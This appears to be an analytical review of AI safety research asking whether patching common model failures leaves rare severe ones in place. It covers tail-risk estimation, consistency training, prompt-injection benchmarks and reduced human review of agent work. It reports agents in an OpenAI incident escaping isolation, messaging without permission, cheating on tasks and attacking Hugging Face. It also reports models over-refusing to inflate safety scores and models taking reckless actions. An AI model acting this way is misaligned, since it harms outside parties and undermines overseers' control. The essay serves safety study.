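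Safety training can also affect more than the start of a response. Qi and colleagues extended its effect by adding examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signals distinguish harmful responses more clearly as the response gets longer. A model may therefore be able to detect that it is giving a harmful answer even when it doesn't stop.

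### Random noise and repeated requests

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) tested whether safety training survives random noise in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each token. The noise raised the rate of harmful responses by up to 27% and affected most of the models they tested. Qwen2.5 was an exception, because its responses went straight from coherent refusals to nonsense or silence.

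This result doesn't test HOT, because Shahani and Scheutz compared each safety-trained model only with and without noise. They would also have needed to add noise to the version from before safety training. Suppose a model answers 70% of harmful requests before safety training, with or without noise, and afterward answers 2% without noise and 29% with it. Safety training would have made the model more sensitive to noise, but even with noise it would answer far fewer harmful requests than before.

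Their statistics are also less convincing than they look. They chose noise levels partly because those levels changed the scores significantly, so significant changes were to be expected. They also concluded that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but they tested this on a model trained on maths problems rather than on refusals.

Even without noise, a model's response to the same request varies by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and collected 10,000 responses to each request.

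| Model | Requests with a harmful response when the model always picks its likeliest next token | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column includes requests that very rarely lead to a harmful response. A request that leads to one in every 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts. A developer could easily miss such a risk in testing, but a model that handles billions of requests would produce many harmful responses.

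The first column also predicts the second imperfectly. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same score in the first, but over many attempts Llama gives harmful responses to more of the requests. A developer who chose between two models by their common failures could choose the one with a greater number of rare failures.

Angell and colleagues didn't test the models before their safety training, so the table can't show whether the training created these rare failures or just didn't remove them. The second seems much more likely, given how often the models without safety training complied in the study by Qi and colleagues.

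Their method could help to test HOT, though, because a researcher could use it to measure rare failures before and after a patch. They sample from a less safe copy of the model, where rare responses are more common, and weight each response based on how likely the original was to produce it. This can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The test would need several wordings of each request, because even a harmless change of wording can alter the probability by orders of magnitude.

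### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

If HOT is right, we can learn little about rare failures from ordinary ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines the narrower question of whether a small set of queries can predict the riskiest query in a much larger set from the same source.

One study estimated, for each query, the probability p that a model would respond with a particular unwanted behaviour. It found that the highest p rises with the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p for the riskiest query by about the same factor.

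Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again at 10,000 queries, it reaches about 2.7, or a probability of about one in 460. If the same happens at 100,000 queries, the riskiest would produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving dangerous chemical or biological information. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down.

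So for one behaviour and one source of queries, a developer can learn something about rare failures without waiting for them. This is only slight evidence against HOT, because the test and the forecast used the same kind of query, and HOT predicts that large failures come from inputs the designer thought unlikely. The forecasts also use small probabilities of a behaviour to predict larger probabilities of the same behaviour, rather than using mild failures to predict severe ones.

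Patching can make such a forecast misleading. If a developer trains the model to refuse the ten riskiest test queries, the method will fit its trend to the remaining, safer queries and forecast a lower risk, even if similar queries outside the test are as risky as before. The developer would need a new set of queries after each patch, just as a planner in the sandpile model would need new measurements after suppression began.

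### Cases where other behaviour got worse

Extra training can damage behaviour that it wasn't meant to change. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) describe how training a model for a new task can weaken its safety even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Developers can add safety examples to prevent this, but *DataRx* (2026) found that while some sets of examples helped a great deal with particular models and tasks, others did little or had negative effects.

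Training that researchers have used to improve behaviour can also backfire. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related inputs, such as the same question with and without a hint about what the user believes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first trained models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied several kinds of consistency training:

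| Fault the model started with | Share of runs in which the fault declined | Average change when training targeted internal activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples) | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) | 25% | +18.8 points |

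The middle column combines all seven methods that they tested, and the last column covers just one of them.

Sycophancy usually increased, but this isn't HOT fragility, because the models were already sycophantic and the training reinforced that fault. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophantic responses are much alike, so a model that becomes more consistent gives them more reliably. Reward hacking takes many forms, so consistency tends to disrupt it. In Llama models already trained on human feedback, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero.

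Another of their results is closer to HOT. On a separate test of harmful requests, which the training didn't target, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. However, almost any further training might have had a similar effect. The initial score may also have been near zero partly because earlier narrow training had left the models giving useless answers, in which case it didn't reflect much safety.

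*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides clearer cases. AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models that already followed instructions. The agents normally tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault. In a side experiment, they worked on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing.

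On that benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%, respectively. A model that originally resisted 60% of the hidden instructions in the last benchmark, for example, would now resist about 55%.

This result meets the test for HOT fragility, but it comes from a single run. In a larger version of the experiment, three groups of agents each worked on a different benchmark of harmful requests. Each group improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods barely changed average results on three benchmarks that the group hadn't seen. This is more consistent with a weakness that was left in place than with HOT.

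Chen and colleagues found another decline when they audited some of the less successful methods. One method slightly improved a model's scores on every deception benchmark the agents were working on, but the model's deception rating in open-ended conversations worsened from 7.5 to 8.1 on a scale of 1 to 10, a statistically significant change. A similarly low-ranked method for prompt injection improved the model's rating from 8.7 to 7.8, so slight benchmark gains didn't always come with a decline elsewhere.

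These two declines are the best evidence here that training against known examples can make a model worse on others. In both cases, though, the fault that got worse was the one the agents were trying to fix. HOT would be more worrying if reducing a mild fault, such as flattery, made a severe one more likely, but neither result shows this.

### Training that helped beyond its target

Results were much better in the main experiment, where Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. For all ten faults, the model trained with the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If training were as likely to hurt as to help on each hidden benchmark, all ten would improve in about 1 in 1,000 experiments.

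Further testing included audits in which another AI model invented new scenarios and held conversations of up to five turns with the trained model. The methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that patching one example of a fault just moves the problem to another. The contrast with the single-benchmark experiment suggests the reason is that a method is less likely to exploit the peculiarities of one test when it has to improve scores on several different ones. Using several tests resembles HOT's remedy of keeping some protection against less common faults. But the hidden benchmarks were chosen to involve the same mechanism as the others, so they couldn't show whether an unrelated fault became more common.

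Chen and colleagues tested whether faults trade off against each other by having agents work on ten faults at once for a week, using two larger models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

| | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Versions that improved on all ten faults | 116 | 141 |
| Versions that got worse on harmful uplift, by any amount | 135 | 51 |
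| Versions with a statistically significant decline on any fault | 2 | 0 |

Harmful uplift, meaning real help with causing harm, was the fault that most often got worse, although most of these declines were small enough to be noise. In the best acceptable version of the 32-billion-parameter model, training closed only 9.4% of the gap on harmful uplift, compared with 53.7% on sexual content. The scoring weighted the ten faults equally, so it did not reward the agents for putting more effort into the most dangerous ones, but a developer could give those faults more weight.

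The experiment shows that a developer can reduce these ten faults together. It can't show what happens to unmeasured faults, because all ten were targets and the researchers rejected any version that did significantly worse on one of them.

Emergent misalignment gives another reason to expect broad improvements. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can learn to misbehave in many other ways, which suggests that its different kinds of misbehaviour probably share a cause. Fixing that cause could reduce several of them at once. This evidence is indirect, because researchers create these faults deliberately, and faults in ordinary models may not be linked in the same way.

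Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model close to those that companies release. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% in an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. The researchers warn that this doesn't show their model was nearly as safe overall. They also didn't test whether the improvements in their main experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

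Rare and unknown faults remain a problem because they have no score for an agent to improve. Similarly, in HOT's allocation model, a fault the designer never listed gets no protection.

### More refusals and missed instructions

In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, the improvements came with lower scores on a test of following instructions. Scores fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the researchers' check, but that check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

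Taken together, the drops probably reflect a real effect. Ten declines out of ten would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times if the results were independent. They weren't fully independent, because the experiment used only five starting models. But even if all the results for each model rose or fell together, the chance would be about one in 32.

Agents could also easily make a model look safer by having it refuse more. Of the 73 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers rejected, 69 refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring version overall was one of these, with a safety score of 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed. In one of the single-benchmark experiments, some rejected versions refused far more, answering as few as 6% of harmless requests.

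Training image classifiers against deliberately altered images often reduced their accuracy on ordinary ones. Safety training for language models can similarly make one kind of failure more common while protecting against another. But refusing a harmless request is usually a mild failure, so safety training of this kind may replace severe failures with frequent small ones, which is the opposite of what the claim about suppression predicts. Missed instructions are a greater concern, because an agent could do serious damage if it ignored a limit on what it was allowed to do.

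### A fairer comparison

System cards, the reports developers publish on how a new model behaves in tests, are hard to use as evidence of HOT because successive models usually differ in much more than their safety training, as Claude Mythos Preview did from its predecessors. If mild misbehaviour declined from one release to the next while severe misbehaviour increased, that would look like HOT, but the other differences between the models could also explain it.

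The tests would also have to match, and even then a small difference between models would be weak evidence. Fraser and colleagues found surprisingly large variation in safety scores after trivial changes to how they trained a model. Severe failures are also so rare that two models could easily differ by a few failures by chance.

A better test would start with several copies of one model that already has some safety training. Researchers would leave some copies unchanged, train others against common faults only, and give the rest the same amount of training spread over common and rare faults. They would test every copy on severe faults chosen in advance and kept out of the training.

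If the copies patched against common faults did worse on these tests than the unpatched copies, that would be HOT fragility. If they did better than the unpatched copies but worse than those with broader training, the patch would have helped, though broader training would have prevented more severe failures for the same effort. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested on small models took about 30 minutes of training each, so researchers could repeat the comparison many times.

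## Fewer visible errors, more delegation: AI agents in use

Tests of a model on its own can't show how people will change their use of it. In the invented example of a patched AI system, users who saw fewer minor errors delegated more tasks, and severe errors became more frequent even though each task was safer. For this to happen in real life, people have to delegate more because visible errors have fallen, and the extra delegation has to lead to severe failures. There is fairly good evidence that people delegate more to AI agents over time. The reasons are much less clear, and hardly anyone has counted the severe failures.

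### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users who have had 750 sessions do it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They interrupt about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are supervising differently rather than simply supervising less.

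That may be just as safe if they notice problems in time. But interrupting an agent doesn't undo an email it has already sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, based on a sample from the service other companies use to build on its models. Many interruptions also aren't responses to mistakes. Only 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, so if that share holds for experienced users, they interrupt for these reasons in about 3% of turns.

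The longest stretches of unsupervised work have grown the most. The median turn still lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. This evidence isn't decisive, because people may switch to a new model gradually, and the company was also improving the product.

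Data on Anthropic's employees come closest to showing that people step in less as errors fall. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, so interventions would have fallen even if employees had kept watching it as closely.

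The comparison between new and experienced users has a selection problem too. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Following the same people over time would help settle this, but it wouldn't show whether severe failures became more common, which Anthropic didn't measure.

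### Twice as many changes and less human review

Developers propose changes to shared code by opening a pull request, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

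| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. AI tools probably caused only part of this increase. The main estimate is that a developer with typical use in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as before adopting the tools.

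Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew roughly ninefold.

Overload is enough to explain the change, although reviewers may have come to trust AI-written code. The company was producing more code than people could check, and it gave much of the checking to automated reviewers. The study therefore shows that people can delegate more work to AI than they can oversee, but not that falling error rates caused the delegation.

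The usual measures of quality barely changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of pull requests. Developers were also not disproportionately likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

But the number of reverts can grow even when the share of changes reverted is stable. The researchers estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level raised each developer's pull requests 1.8-fold and reverts 1.4-fold, which means that a smaller share of changes was reverted.

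### Why a flat revert rate can't show rare defects

Suppose developers revert 2% of all changes, and 5 changes in every 100,000 contain a serious defect, such as one that exposes customers' data. If serious defects doubled and developers reverted every one of them, the revert rate would rise from 2% to 2.005%, and an equally small fall in ordinary reverts would hide the increase.

Developers also don't revert every serious defect. They may fix it with a new change or not notice it for months. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

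Even a complete count of serious defects might not settle the question. The company labelled about 59,000 of the pull requests as written by AI. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, about three of these would contain a serious defect. If the rate doubled, about six would, but even without an increase, six or more would occur by chance about one time in 12.

Findings from other projects differ on how closely people check AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, but were merged faster.

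Differences between developers may explain part of the pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. AI-assisted pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. The heavily automated contributors it calls fleet operators already had a lower review rate than others in early 2024, about 50%, before coding agents were in use. Their rate later fell below 30%.

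### Why a better-behaved model could carry more risk

Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it doesn't believe the model has any significant coherent misaligned goals (quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*). To explain how its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest, the company compares it to a careful, seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice (quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). Transformer explains that people hire skilled guides to take them to dangerous places.

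The guide has the skill to take clients to dangerous places, and the clients go because they trust the guide. Anthropic makes a similar argument about the model, based on both its capability and how people use it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the card, lists two further concerns: more capable models choose methods that are harder for people to check, and people have a natural incentive to oversee them less.

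The total risk can be written as

tasks per week × severe failures per task × harm per failure

Suppose a new model has half as many severe failures per task, but each one does three times as much harm because the model is more capable. Total harm rises by half if people give it the same number of tasks as the old model, and triples if they give it twice as many.

Anthropic's claim is a judgement about risk, not evidence that severe failures increased. New models also don't always behave better than earlier ones. Anthropic rated the later Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in behavioural tests, and reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

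### Errors that spread from agent to agent

People increasingly delegate to groups of agents that pass work to each other. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread in such groups in *From Spark to Fire* by planting one false claim and tracking which agents came to rely on it. Across six widely used software frameworks, they found that a single error could lead to widespread failure.

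They also fitted a model of this spread to groups with different layouts:

| Layout | Final share of agents relying on the false claim | Chance per round that an agent drops it |
|---|---|---|
| All communication goes through a central agent | 100% | 0% |
| Agents communicate with each other directly | 98% | 2.5% |
| Work passes through layers | 92% | 0.5% |
| Layers, with links between agents in the same layer | 82% | 2.0% |

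Agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it. A planted error usually spread through most of the group instead of dying out early, which doesn't look like self-organized criticality. Real errors may spread less easily, though, and Xie and colleagues note that working together helps agents filter out independent mistakes. Problems arise when agents repeatedly reuse each other's claims. Software that traced claims through the group and stepped in when necessary kept the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

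If small errors start the cascades, preventing small errors should prevent large failures too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

But people could cancel the benefit by building longer chains of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of making an error that nobody corrects. A chain of ten agents then fails 9.6% of the time. If a patch cuts each agent's error rate to 0.1% and people respond by building chains of 100, the failure rate is still 9.5%, and each failure now affects a much larger task.

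Developers may be able to estimate this risk before a cascade happens. Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) ran the same tasks with and without a planted error and measured how each agent responded. They combined these responses to predict how strongly the error would affect the final output. Across six arrangements of agents, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. The measurements show how much the output changes rather than how often the system fails, but they are still useful for finding weak points. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved evidence to the agents their method identified, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

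### Many agents that share one model

Adding agents to check each other's work helps less if they all use the same model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such agents tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at correcting each other.

Suppose three agents check every piece of work, and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three. But if half of the errors each agent misses are of a kind that none of them can detect, about 5% get past all three, or 50 times as many.

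A patch could make these agents look much better without making the group safer. If it removed every miss except those from the shared blind spot, each agent would miss half as many errors, but about 5% of errors would still get past all three. The company that He and colleagues studied could have this problem if its automated reviewers use the same model that wrote the code.

A useful study would compare groups of agents that all use one model with groups of equally capable agents that use several. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) includes chains that mix models from three developers. But a mixed chain might do better just because it contains a stronger model, so a fair comparison would have to account for each model's individual accuracy.

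### How the Hugging Face attack spread

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how this spread:

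- Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the message board.
- By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it.
- About 700 of these took part in the attack.
- Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in.

Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the tasks and because they tended to help other agents. Some also took on work that other agents assigned. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise lists agents adopting each other's goals as one of four contributing patterns.

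The agents also had a lot in common before they made contact. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved. Many agents might therefore have tried to cheat without encouragement. But it is very unlikely that they would have independently chosen the same outside company within hours of each other, so the messages must explain much of the spread.

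The shared model probably made the agents respond to those messages in similar ways. The 95% figure doesn't prove this, because OpenAI may just have launched far more copies of that model. Copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also joined the attack, so the behaviour could spread between models.

The incident isn't evidence that suppressing small failures causes large ones. A few days earlier, OpenAI had blocked one of the agents' routes into its systems and rebuilt the affected software, which erased a previous message board. The agents then made a new one, so the repair failed to stop the behaviour. But OpenAI doesn't list the repair among the four contributing patterns, which include cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, and communicating without permission.

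### Separating capability from the response to reliability

A new model that makes fewer visible errors can usually do more as well. People may delegate more to it because they trust it or because it can handle tasks the old one couldn't. Most data on delegation don't separate these two reasons.

He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience with AI tools by looking for jumps in the number of pull requests after three model releases. As a check, they also tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases. They doubt that records of which model each developer used would help much, because developers take up new models gradually while also using AI more. They recommend comparing several companies, or introducing the tools at different times.

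An experiment could separate capability from reliability by randomly assigning teams to three groups:

| Group | Model | Minor errors that users see |
|---|---|---|
| A | Older | The usual number |
| B | Older, plus a tool that fixes some minor errors before users see them | Fewer |
| C | Newer and more capable | As few as in group B |

Groups A and B have the same model, so if group B delegated more than group A, the cause would be the fall in visible errors. If group C delegated more than group B, the cause would be the newer model's other abilities. The researchers would record how many tasks each team delegated, how often it approved actions automatically and how much of the work people reviewed.

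Severe failures would probably be too rare to count directly. The researchers could instead plant serious defects in some of the code and measure what share of them people catch, with a safeguard to keep any missed defects from reaching customers. With 200 planted defects per group, a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 45% would be very unlikely to happen by chance. This would measure whether people still catch the kinds of defect the researchers thought to plant, but not whether the newer model introduces unexpected kinds of severe failure.
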